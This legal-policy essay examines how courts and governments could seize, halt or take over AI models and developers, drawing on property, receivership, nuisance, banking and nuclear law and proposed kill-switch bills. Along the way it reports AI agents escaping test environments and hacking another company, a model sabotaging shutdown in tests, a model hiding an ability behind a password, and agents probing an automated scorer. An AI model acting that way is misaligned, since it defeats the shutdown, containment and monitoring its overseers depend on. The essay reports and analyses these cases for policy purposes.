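The paper concedes that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and concludes that governments should act early. That reasoning is sound for cheap measures such as recording where large numbers of chips go, because the records would also help enforce existing export controls. It is much less convincing for restrictions on research, which would be expensive, hard to define and, in the United States, open to challenge under the First Amendment.

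## Where company and property law fit AI systems badly

Courts know how to take chips and data centres away from someone. Taking a trained model is harder, because lawyers developed the rules on seizure, receivership and injunctions for things that stay where they are and do nothing by themselves. Judges have already extended those rules to trade secrets, domain names and cryptocurrency, and the results give a fair idea of how well the rules would work on AI.

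### Seizing something that anyone can copy

When an owner is unknown or out of reach, a court can sometimes proceed against the property itself. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) cites American cases against 422 casks of wine in 1828 and against packages of Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness in 1941. The judgment binds everyone with an interest in the property, and an official who seizes a physical object such as a cask of wine leaves nobody else in possession of it.

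A domain name such as example.com has no physical location, so a law Congress passed in 1999 treats it as located where its registry is. A trademark owner who cannot reach the holder of an infringing name can sue the name itself there. Because the registry keeps the master list of names, a court with power over the registry can have the name transferred to someone else.

Cryptocurrency is closer to model weights. Whoever knows a secret number called a private key can spend the coins, and anyone who has the number can copy it. In 2022 US investigators decrypted a file holding the keys to about 94,000 bitcoin, then worth $3.6 billion, that had been stolen from the exchange Bitfinex. Because the suspects might have kept another copy of the file, the investigators moved the coins to an address whose key only the government held, which made the old keys useless.

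Nobody can do the same with model weights. A bitcoin has one current address because thousands of computers keep the same ledger of who holds what, but model weights have no such ledger, so every copy works.

Trade-secret law is a better guide, because judges in those cases expect copying and give their orders to people. In 2017 the self-driving car company Waymo accused Uber of benefiting from about 14,000 confidential files that an engineer had downloaded before leaving Waymo. The judge ordered Uber to return the files, keep the engineer away from the disputed technology and account for everyone who had seen the files. A similar order could require an AI developer to list every server, backup and customer that holds a copy of its model. Since 2016 federal judges have also had the power, in extraordinary circumstances, to order stolen trade secrets seized without warning, with a hearing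 within seven days. But only the secret's owner can request a seizure, and the developer normally owns the weights.

These orders depend on people who fear being in contempt of court, so they would do little about a thief abroad or a copy that an AI agent had made of its own model. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are fairly relaxed about such copies in *How to Count AIs*. They compare weights in a folder to DNA in a test tube, because a model can do nothing until it has hardware to run on. If so, an outsider who has lost track of the weights can still try to control the hardware. But in *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic research from October 2026 and warn that models may soon be able to replicate themselves without access to data centres.

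### When the people at risk own nothing

The law of waste and the rules on receivers protect people with a stake in an asset, but most people a dangerous model could hurt have no stake in it. A receiver whose only task was to protect OpenAI's property would have had little reason, apart from the risk of a lawsuit, to object when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

However, the victims have property of their own. In 2010 Microsoft wanted to disable Waledac, a network of hijacked computers that was flooding its Hotmail service with spam. Microsoft did not own those computers, but the harm to its own services was enough for a judge to order the .com registry to cut off 277 domain names. Other recipients of the spam benefited too. Hugging Face could make a similar claim about its own servers. Such a claim is difficult to make before an attack, when nobody knows whose servers the agents will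 reach.

An attorney general can avoid that difficulty by suing over a public nuisance, which under California law is something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on this basis on 16 November 2026. The state argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users from OpenAI's unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta called the July attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After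 the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

The order California wants would require OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state is also seeking profits from the alleged misconduct and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit, the penalty would be $400,000. The court could find many more violations by counting misleading statements to the public, but the order would probably still matter more than the penalty.

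Judges disagree about how far public nuisance extends. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld much of a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint decades earlier. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment because it did not want nuisance law to cover the marketing of lawful products. Agents that escape from a test and break into another company's computers are more like fumes drifting out of a factory, a traditional subject of nuisance law, than like a product on sale. California's claim about testing therefore looks stronger than a nuisance claim about a chatbot that people choose to use.

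### When running the business is the danger

Receivers tend to keep a business open because it is worth more that way, as the receiver for Uncle Nearest has done. At an AI developer, the activity that earns the most money could also be the most dangerous. A receiver who took a profitable model offline as a precaution might have to justify the lost income to the lender that had asked for the receivership.

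But a receiver's basic job is to preserve property, which does not always mean using it. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, its new managers moved coins into offline wallets and never reopened the exchange. The court later approved a plan under which most customers would get back more than the dollar value of their accounts on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. A judge could likewise order a receiver to lock a model's weights away until someone had tested them. Federal receivers must also obey the laws of the state where the property is, so a state safety law would bind the receiver as it bound the developer.

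FTX's managers were lucky that some of its coins and its stake in Anthropic rose in value while they waited. An unused frontier model loses value as competitors release better ones, so the lender would push for a quick restart or sale. As in bankruptcy, nobody would automatically represent the public against that pressure.

### Halts that cause harm

Unlike grounding a plane, abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can be dangerous, because it can release heat, pressure or toxic gas that the running process keeps in check. American workplace-safety law accounts for this risk. Perez points out that when a judge halts work because of an imminent danger, the order may not exclude the people needed to stop the work "in a safe and orderly manner".

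Some AI systems will need the same care. Perez imagines a misaligned agent that controls a country's energy supply and diverts power from its desalination plants. Switching off the agent would not restart the plants, and the population might go without most of its drinking water for days. In less dramatic cases, an agent may still leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, so an order to stop it should cover those too.

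It is hard to tell how badly hospitals or utilities would suffer if a leading model suddenly became unavailable. The faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike released in July 2024 is a better guide than the June withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals had to postpone operations. Fable 5 had been public for three days when it was withdrawn, so few customers could have come to depend on it.

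Judges can order a gradual halt. In 2011 the FBI seized servers that criminals had been using to misdirect about four million infected computers. The computers relied on those servers to look up domain names, so turning the servers off would have cut the victims off from most of the internet. A judge let a nonprofit, the Internet Systems Consortium, run replacement servers that gave correct results for 120 days, and later extended the arrangement to July 2012.

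A court could similarly order a developer to keep serving specified hospitals while they moved to another model. However, the substitute might not do its work as well as the honest servers did theirs. If the hospitals kept using the dangerous model during the move, the developer would have to keep running it, though for far fewer users.

### Judging a model from its records

An experienced receiver can learn a lot about an unfamiliar distillery in a week from its bank statements, contracts and stock records. Logs are just as useful for learning what an AI system has done. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from July's attack on the company, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They believed the agent was looking for materials and solutions related to the test it was taking.

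Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reached a different conclusion. According to their report, which Perez cites, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and seemed mainly interested in how the automated scorer worked, rather than in stealing the answers. Both teams were competent and had detailed records, yet they disagreed about what the agents were after, which a receiver would want to know before restarting them.

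Some models can also mislead the people testing them. In one demonstration that Perez describes, researchers trained a model to hide an ability unless the user supplied a password. Dishonest managers falsify accounts too, but those accounts don't change in response to being inspected, as a model's behavior can.

In trade-secret disputes, judges sometimes appoint a neutral expert, called a special master, to examine both companies' source code in confidence and report whether one copied the other. A judge could ask an AI testing organisation to examine a model on the same terms, which would weaken any argument that the weights were too secret to inspect. This should work for narrow questions, such as whether a new filter blocks a known attack, but much less well for deciding whether a model is safe in general, because experts have no agreed test for that.

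### Systems that act faster than judges

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent allegedly escaped from its test environment during a training run and accessed an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened. No court could have acted in time, and Blycha and colleagues argue more generally that courts resolve questions about AI agents slowly and after the event, while the agents act immediately.

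Judges can save some time by acting before the other side knows about the case, as the judge in the Waledac case did. The issuer of the dollar-backed token Tether can act much faster, freezing the tokens at a particular address without finding out who holds them. Compound, a cryptocurrency lending service, delays changes to its software for two days after users approve them, which gives anyone who objects time to withdraw their money.

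A court could order an AI developer to build in comparable limits. The order might require a delay before an agent makes a large payment, or an automatic halt whenever an agent leaves its test environment. Perez explains that such limits can work even on an uncooperative model, because a model can only request an action such as sending an email, and ordinary software with access to the email account has to carry it out. The developer can put the limit in that software. But agents have escaped from supposedly secure environments before, and a limit written in advance only covers dangers that somebody anticipated.

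### When an AI system is the manager

Suppose a company has an AI agent manage an investment fund, and the agent starts trading on stolen information. A judge would order the company to stop the trading, and the company would cancel the agent's access to the accounts. The company could not blame the agent. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, which claimed that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. An AI system also cannot formally join the board of a Delaware corporation, because the state requires directors to be human.

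Replacing an AI agent might achieve less than replacing a director, because the new agent may be another copy of the same model with the same instructions. An AI agent also has no career or house to lose, so it lacks a deterrent that keeps most human trustees from stealing.

A judge also could not rely on telling the agent to stop. In 2025 tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Such tests are artificial, and Perez notes that resistance was much rarer, around 16%, in a benchmark of realistic and harmless situations. Even at that rate, a court would want to address its order to whoever controls the accounts or servers.

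Finding that person may be the hardest part. The agent's owner could be abroad, dead, penniless or hidden behind several other agents. Courts have already faced this problem with cryptocurrency projects that claim to have nobody in charge. In 2022 a US regulator sued Ooki DAO, a trading service whose users governed it by online vote, and delivered the papers through its website's help chat and a post in its discussion forum. Nobody defended it. The judge held that the regulator could sue the users collectively as an association, fined the association $643,542 and ordered its website offline.

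The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that disguises where cryptocurrency came from, under a statute that lets it block foreigners' property. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the statute did not cover the service's unchangeable programs because they were not property, since nobody could own or control them. An AI agent would be easier to stop than those programs as long as it had to rent computing power from an identifiable company.

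| Who stands behind the agent | Whom a court could order | What the court could take |
|---|---|---|
| A company that uses it to manage money | The company and its directors | The company's assets |
| A group of users who govern by vote | The group, and any members or website hosts it can find | Shared funds, if someone can reach the keys |
| Nobody that anyone can identify | Computing suppliers, exchanges and token issuers | Money that passes through those firms |

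### The A-corp proposal

Arbel and colleagues want to create a new kind of company for AI agents, called an algorithmic corporation or A-corp. People would own it and AI systems would run it. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and defend lawsuits. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A human owner registers the A-corp and discloses who owns it.
2. The owner gives an AI manager a secret digital key that lets it act for the company.
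3. The manager issues more limited permissions to other agents, such as permission to spend up to $100.
4. A bank or supplier checks each permission against a public registry before dealing with the agent.
5. The company answers for everything that agents do with valid permissions, even if one of them ignored the manager's wishes.

The A-corp, a company managed by AI agents, is meant to let victims trace an agent's actions to a human being and to give the agents themselves a reason to behave. Arbel and colleagues expect an AI manager to look after the company's money because it needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal. It would therefore share control only with agents whose goals it trusted. An A-corp that gave control to the wrong agents would lose its assets in lawsuits or waste them, and eventually could not pay for the computing power its managers run on.

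The key would also help an outsider take control. A receiver who obtained it could cancel every permission and install a new manager without first working out how many agents had been involved. Thieves would want it for the same reason. Perez describes an agent that gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

Arbel and colleagues don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its credentials beforehand, and criminals prefer not to be identified. They would eventually make registration compulsory for agents that deal with the public, and might make businesses share liability if they fail to check for registration. The law professor Lynn LoPucki would instead ban algorithms from running companies, expecting such companies to be useful mainly for crime. Arbel and colleagues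 reply that governments could enforce registration by denying unregistered agents access to American markets and computing power.

Blycha and colleagues propose a registry without the new kind of company. They would register AI systems as legal objects, each tied to an identifiable person or organisation, and check an agent's authority whenever it acts. This would make it easier to find the responsible person without giving the agent a company to run, but it would not give the agent assets to lose.

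Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, written before the A-corp proposal, objects to making AI systems legal persons at all, because developers could "hide behind synthetic fronts" and tell a victim to collect damages from a machine that owns nothing. Chesterman would rather make AI systems' actions traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security against possible harm. But Chesterman accepts that AI systems could have corporate structures if the limits on liability were transparent, which is close to the A-corp proposal, since A-corps would have human owners on a public record.

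Owners of an A-corp would normally risk only what they had invested, though, which could leave too little at stake to deter fraud. Suppose an A-corp has $1 million and could commit a fraud that would earn $3 million, with a 25% chance that a court finds out and takes everything. On average, the A-corp gains 0.75 × $3 million − 0.25 × $1 million, or $2 million, however much the victims lose. The average gain would disappear only if the A-corp had at least $9 million to lose. Ordinary companies with few assets create the same problem. Requiring a minimum amount of capital, in line with Chesterman's call for financial security, would reduce it.

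No realistic minimum would cover the damage from a catastrophe, and an agent planning one might not expect to need money afterwards. Arbel and colleagues argue that A-corps would make honest behaviour more rewarding, and that other A-corps would have reason to defend a legal order they profit from. This is plausible for agents that want to keep trading, but people fear other kinds of agents more.

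Courts could dissolve an A-corp that had gone wrong. Alexander and colleagues observe that the law can create or end a company but not a river, and it cannot create or end a file of model weights either. Dissolving the A-corp would close its bank account and cancel its permissions. To stop the model, the court would still have to find every copy or give orders to whoever was running it.

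## Emergency laws proposed for AI, and takeover powers over banks and nuclear plants

American legislators have started to write emergency powers specifically for AI, so that officials would not have to stretch export or consumer protection laws to cover it. None of the main proposals would let the government run an AI developer, though existing law lets it run a failed bank and, in some circumstances, a nuclear plant.

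### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. In arguing for it, they cited an incident that month in which about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. The bill went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

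The bill covers a company that operates a large AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. A system counts as large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly qualify. A laboratory that had not yet sold anything would not qualify, however dangerous its models, and a company that only published weights for download probably would not either. The Secretary could close these gaps when updating the two definitions, which the department would have to do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

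Covered companies would have to maintain the technical means to stop a model, which Korea's emergency shutdown law only recommends. They would also have to report covered incidents within 15 days. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
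- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

The bill exempts anything that happens during structured testing, so it is unclear whether the Hugging Face incident would count. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents were taking an internal test of their hacking ability without the filters that block such work in its public products. They exploited an unknown flaw in the software that supplied code packages to the test environment, then moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached a machine with internet access. The better reading is that the exemption ended when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming,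 the main kind of testing it exempts, as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could still argue that the whole incident was structured testing.

One of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The bill's definitions leave it unclear whether an order could cover a model that no customer can use. OpenAI itself deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

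*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from the office of Congressman Ted Lieu, also presents the bill as an answer to the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, for which the government had to "awkwardly use an export law". The bill probably would not have authorised that shutdown. Researchers had got around Fable's filters, and the model had done what they asked. A government lawyer might call that pursuing a goal Anthropic did not intend, but the bill's examples of loss of control all involve a model acting against its instructions or controls. The researchers were looking for a weakness, so they may also have been doing structured testing.

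Perez criticises the bill for responding to completed incidents instead of imminent harm. This is a serious weakness when people misuse a model, because officials who learned that someone was using one to plan an attack might have to wait for 10 deaths before acting. It matters less for the other three kinds of incident, which require no injury. An agent that hides a trivial action from a monitor meets the definition, so the Secretary might often have grounds for an order against a developer whose agents misbehave.

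### What a shutdown order would involve

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. It could require the company to suspend one user, block a pattern of use, cut off all users, stop the model's output or shut the system down. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

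The company would carry out the order and confirm it, and officials would check, inspecting the site if necessary. The company would also have to notify users as far as practicable and preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the record of what the system did. Keeping these would let investigators study why the model misbehaved, which they could not do after a deletion order like those the Federal Trade Commission has used, but it would also leave the dangerous weights with the company that had lost control of the model.

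A company that objects would have 48 hours after receiving the order to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer. Without an answer by then, the petition would fail automatically.

The company could also seek review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and no special standard for suspending an order in the meantime, so the company would probably have to meet the usual tests for a stay. Anthropic failed to meet them in the same court when it challenged the Pentagon's designation.

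Disobeying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. Both fines would require notice and a chance for a hearing. Even the larger fine is modest for a leading developer. Anthropic, for example, expects to pay SpaceX about $100 million a day for computing power once SpaceX has delivered all of it. The Attorney General could also sue for an injunction, and executives would probably worry more about being held in contempt for violating it than about the fines.

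The bill gives officials no power to take possession of anything. If a company refused to carry out an order, they could not enter its data centre and carry it out themselves. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the law would still rely on the cooperation of private companies. An order would have no expiry date, and the bill does not set out what a developer must do to get its model back.

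### OpenAI's 35-second stop

A duty to maintain a shutdown system might not cost the largest developers much, since they already have some of the equipment. On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, which can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). Each job has an ID number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once somebody halts the job, Control Room rejects its later requests. If Control Room breaks down, every job stops. The delay comes from a cache that helps the system handle the volume of requests, and OpenAI is working to remove the delay.

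Deciding to stop a run can take far longer than stopping it. When an agent reached an outside chatbot in September, the run continued for more than two hours after the alarm. It did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected, and there was confusion about whether it should, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. A faster switch would not have settled that confusion. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a Secretary who knew much less about a run than its developer would have to consult two other officials before deciding.

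Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems, and the company's public services have separate ways to take a model down. Because halting an agent does not undo what it has already done, OpenAI also tries to contain its agents. It has cut frontier training off from the live internet since the Hugging Face incident, and it uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of containment, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

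### Blocking a model before release

Other proposals would let the government block a model's release. Anthropic (2026) published one, the *Advanced AI Framework*, in June, days before the government shut down two of the company's models. It would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen those dangers. They would also have to publish their findings and engage an independent evaluator.

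Under one of the approaches Anthropic describes, a government agency could act on any of four grounds:

- the developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was not qualified or had a stake in the result;
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the model's safeguards working.

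The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases it could also seek limits on models already in use.

Anthropic suggests several safeguards that legislators could combine. They could require the agency to go to court for every remedy, but allow temporary emergency measures that would lapse unless a judge upheld them. They could also bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. This would protect a developer from an official with a grudge, but it could leave the agency unable to act if its own testers found a danger that the developer and the evaluator had both missed. Developers might also choose lenient evaluators, so Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

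OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release. Anthropic's proposal is stronger on this point, though Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in the U.S. Congress's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The Energy Department would run the tests and could demand a model's code, training data and weights, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that did not take part could not release its model, even as a free download, and would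 face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The ban would apply only to developers that don't take part in the tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could release its model even if the results were terrible. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent regulation within 360 days, and Congress could then create a power to refuse approval. The department would also have to develop options for government control, including nationalisation, in case the tests suggested that artificial superintelligence was likely.

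Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, this bill would give the government a copy of the weights on request. The Energy Department has some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, so it might be able to run the model on them. Having a copy would make the tests more thorough, but it would also give spies another place to steal the weights.

The AI Kill Switch Act's threshold is $100 million, so the amount of computing needed to reach it would change with chip prices, while the other two thresholds are fixed numbers of operations. Suppose a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. Reaching Anthropic's threshold would then cost about $14 million and reaching the senators' about $139 million, while $100 million would buy roughly 7 × 10²⁵ operations. If the rental price halved, $100 million would buy twice as many operations, and a model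 just above the Act's threshold could fall below it. Cheaper chips would bring more developers over the other two thresholds.

### Perez's two layers

Perez starts from the problem that no single company controls everything an AI agent needs. An outsider could interrupt an agent in at least six places:

- the model;
- the agent's connections to tools and services;
- the server that runs the agent's program;
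- the servers that run the model;
- the chips;
- the power supply.

Perez would require each firm that controls one of these to keep a way to stop it. When serious harm is imminent, an agency could then order cloud companies, model hosts and the services that carry an agent's requests to halt a specified activity.

Voluntary cooperation between such firms has worked before, but with limits. Antivirus companies and internet registries formed a coalition to contain the Conficker worm, which began infecting computers in 2008. According to a participant quoted by Perez, the coalition could not force its members to do anything because they would have quit.

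Perez's orders would contain much of what the AI Kill Switch Act leaves out. Each order would give reasons and would expire after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary. It would also state the conditions for restarting and who could certify that they had been met. Firms would need a way to authenticate orders, because otherwise anyone impersonating an official could shut down a competitor or a hospital's systems.

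Perez's second layer of reforms is designed for cases where a stop fails. Equipment that an agent controls would have a manual switch that anyone present could use. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, and some irreversible actions, such as deleting files, would take effect only after a delay. These measures would help even against a model on private hardware that no order could reach, but they would be expensive because every hospital and utility would need to keep staff who could work without the AI.

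The table compares when officials could act under each proposal and what would bring the restriction to an end.

| Proposal | When officials could act | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a covered incident | Nothing specified |
| Anthropic's framework | After an inadequate evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Correcting the problem, in the case of a ban on further releases |
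| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | When a developer does not take part in testing | Taking part (the programme itself would end after seven years) |
| Perez's emergency power | When serious harm is imminent | A short time limit, unless officials justify a renewal |

### How regulators take over a bank

Banking law goes further than any of these proposals because it lets regulators replace a company's managers and take over its owners' powers. To take over a bank, its state or federal regulator usually closes it and appoints the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, as receiver to sell the bank or wind it up. In a conservatorship, the bank keeps operating under official control while the conservator tries to restore or sell it.

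Federal law lists thirteen grounds for taking over a bank. The most familiar are financial, such as being unable to pay depositors. Others concern the managers' conduct, such as hiding records from examiners or wilfully violating a final order to stop a practice, and can apply even if the bank is solvent. Regulators can also take over a bank that is in an unsafe or unsound condition.

Regulators must normally put a bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days if its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets or less. Tangible equity is roughly what would be left for the owners after the bank paid its debts. Congress added this rule in 1991, after regulators had let many failing savings institutions stay open while their losses grew.

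A planned takeover usually happens over a weekend:

1. In the preceding weeks, the FDIC studies the bank's books and confidentially invites other banks to bid for it.
2. The regulator closes the bank, usually on a Friday evening, and appoints the FDIC as receiver.
3. The FDIC immediately acquires the legal powers of the shareholders, directors and officers.
4. Its staff secure the premises and reconcile the accounts.
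5. The buyer reopens the branches by Monday, often with most of the same employees.

Silicon Valley Bank failed too quickly for the FDIC to find a buyer first. On 9 March 2023 its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, and California's regulator closed it the next morning. The FDIC therefore moved the business into a temporary bank with a new chief executive the following Monday. To keep the staff, it offered them 45 days of work at one and a half times their pay. First Citizens agreed to buy most of the business two weeks later.

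A bank can challenge a receiver's appointment in court within 30 days, but judges generally cannot interfere with the receiver's work in the meantime. In 1947 the Supreme Court accepted that a savings institution could be seized before a hearing. Shareholders usually get nothing because no money is left after creditors' claims. A federal appeals court has held that such a seizure is not a taking, partly because anyone who goes into banking accepts close supervision.

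A separate procedure, created by the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, covers large financial companies whose failure could endanger the financial system. The Treasury Secretary usually needs recommendations from the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, each backed by a two-thirds vote of its board. If the company objects, a judge has 24 hours to decide in secret, and the government wins automatically if the judge does not rule in time. Regulators have never used this procedure, so nobody knows whether a judge could review such a case properly in a day.

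### Taking over a nuclear plant

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can take possession of a nuclear plant if it has revoked the plant's licence but "public convenience and necessity" requires the plant to keep running. The Commission can then have the plant operated until someone obtains a new licence. It must first consult the other regulators responsible for the plant.

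In cases of extreme importance to national defence or public health and safety, the Commission can enter and operate a plant, or take back its nuclear material, before the usual hearings. It has similar powers if Congress declares war or a national emergency. The government must pay just compensation for using a plant under any of these powers.

The Commission has never taken over a commercial power plant. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, its officials advised the utility, but the utility's staff stayed at the controls. An inspector could not simply have replaced them, because reactor operators need individual licences and train on a simulator that reproduces their own control room. To use its legal power to operate a plant, the Commission would therefore depend on people who usually work for the plant's owner.

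### What an AI takeover law would need

An AI law would need a trigger that officials could prove. Regulators can measure a bank's capital from its accounts, but nobody has an equivalent number for the danger of a model. Banking law also allows takeovers based on a bank's conduct, and those grounds would transfer better. A developer might face a takeover if it refused a lawful shutdown order, hid test results from examiners or repeatedly failed to secure its weights. Officials could prove these from records without settling how dangerous the model was. But these grounds would not cover a careful, honest developer that had built a catastrophically dangerous model, so the law would also need a power to block releases, like Anthropic's.

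A government taking over an AI developer would also need people who could run it. The FDIC handled more than 500 bank failures between 2008 and 2014, which gave its staff practice. A government team might take over one AI developer in a decade, and the outside engineers who best understood the developer's systems would mostly work for its competitors. Large banks have to file plans for winding them up, known as living wills. A similar plan for an AI developer could list every copy of its weights, who holds the keys and which customers could not safely lose the service. The team could rehearse the plan with the developer each year, though it would probably still have to pay the existing staff to stay.

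Running a large AI developer during a takeover could cost billions of dollars a month. Anthropic's commitments due within a year come to $69.8 billion, or about $5.8 billion a month, so a three-month takeover could require roughly $17 billion for those bills alone. The developer's revenue would normally cover part of this, but much of that revenue would disappear if officials had taken its best model offline. Banks pay premiums into the FDIC's insurance fund, which held about $128 billion at the end of 2022. The FDIC first estimated that Silicon Valley Bank's failure would cost the fund $20 billion. Congress could make AI developers pay into a similar fund, or it could suspend their bills during a takeover. Suspending the bills would shift the cost to suppliers.

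Compensation would be a bigger problem than it is in banking. A developer could be worth a trillion dollars when the government took it over, and it would not have accepted the risk of a takeover in return for a licence, because no such licence exists. Congress could create one. In a 1984 case about Monsanto's pesticide data, the Supreme Court let the government require companies to disclose safety data in return for permission to sell a hazardous product. In the later case about raisins, the Court refused to extend that reasoning to an ordinary food. A frontier model seems closer to a pesticide than to raisins, but a takeover demands much more than disclosure.

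A court should review a takeover quickly, but the Dodd-Frank rule that the government wins by default if the judge misses the deadline seems wrong for AI. A failing bank can collapse while a judge deliberates, but officials could halt a dangerous model at once and take possession of it only after a judge approved. If the developer refused to halt, they could take temporary custody immediately and return the weights unless a judge confirmed the order within, say, ten days. The judge would need an independent technical expert, whom the court could choose in advance.

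The law should also set an end date. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that support the American mortgage market, entered conservatorship in September 2008 and were still there at the start of 2025. Neither could leave without the government's agreement. A long takeover would damage an AI developer even more, because its models would quickly become outdated. A limit of a few weeks would be more suitable, with new evidence required for each renewal.

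### The danger of abuse

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also show how a government can profit from a takeover. In 2012 their conservator agreed to pay nearly all their profits to the Treasury. Shareholders sued, and in 2021 the Supreme Court held that the conservator had stayed within its powers, because the statute let it consider the public interest as well as the companies' interests. A jury later awarded shareholders about $612 million on a separate contract claim, but the award did not end the conservatorship.

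By taking over an AI developer, the government could gain the use of its models as well as its money. On the first evening after being appointed, a conservator with the powers of Anthropic's board could have dropped the limits that the Pentagon objected to. The company could not easily have sued, because the conservator would also have controlled its lawyers.

The AI Kill Switch Act carries less of this danger because it never gives officials the model. Officials could still use the Act to pressure a developer, since the grounds for an order are broad and an order can last indefinitely. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress but not to the public, and the bill exempts the company's confidential submissions from freedom-of-information laws. Officials might get what they wanted just by mentioning the power. The Center for American Progress argues that the June order against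 Anthropic had this effect, turning the government's voluntary testing arrangement into a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only.

Lieu and Moran can reply that officials already have this kind of influence and that a statute would at least set a procedure. But their bill would leave the export-control power in place. An official who wanted to avoid the report to Congress could still send a private letter under that power, so Congress would have to restrict it too.

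A government that had to take possession of a developer's model could do so with much narrower powers than a bank's receiver has. The Atomic Energy Act, which lets the government take nuclear material without running the plant, is a useful precedent. Officials could hold the model's weights and the keys to them, while the law forbade anyone to run, copy or retrain the model except for court-approved testing. These powers would be enough if a developer refused to shut a model down or could not keep it secure, and they would give officials less to gain from an unjustified seizure. Hospitals or utilities might still need the model, so a judge would have to approve a limited service for them. The seizure would also not cover any copies that the developer had hidden or lost. A court could enforce these limits more easily than a general duty to act in the public interest, because it could check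 independently kept logs to see whether anyone had run the model.
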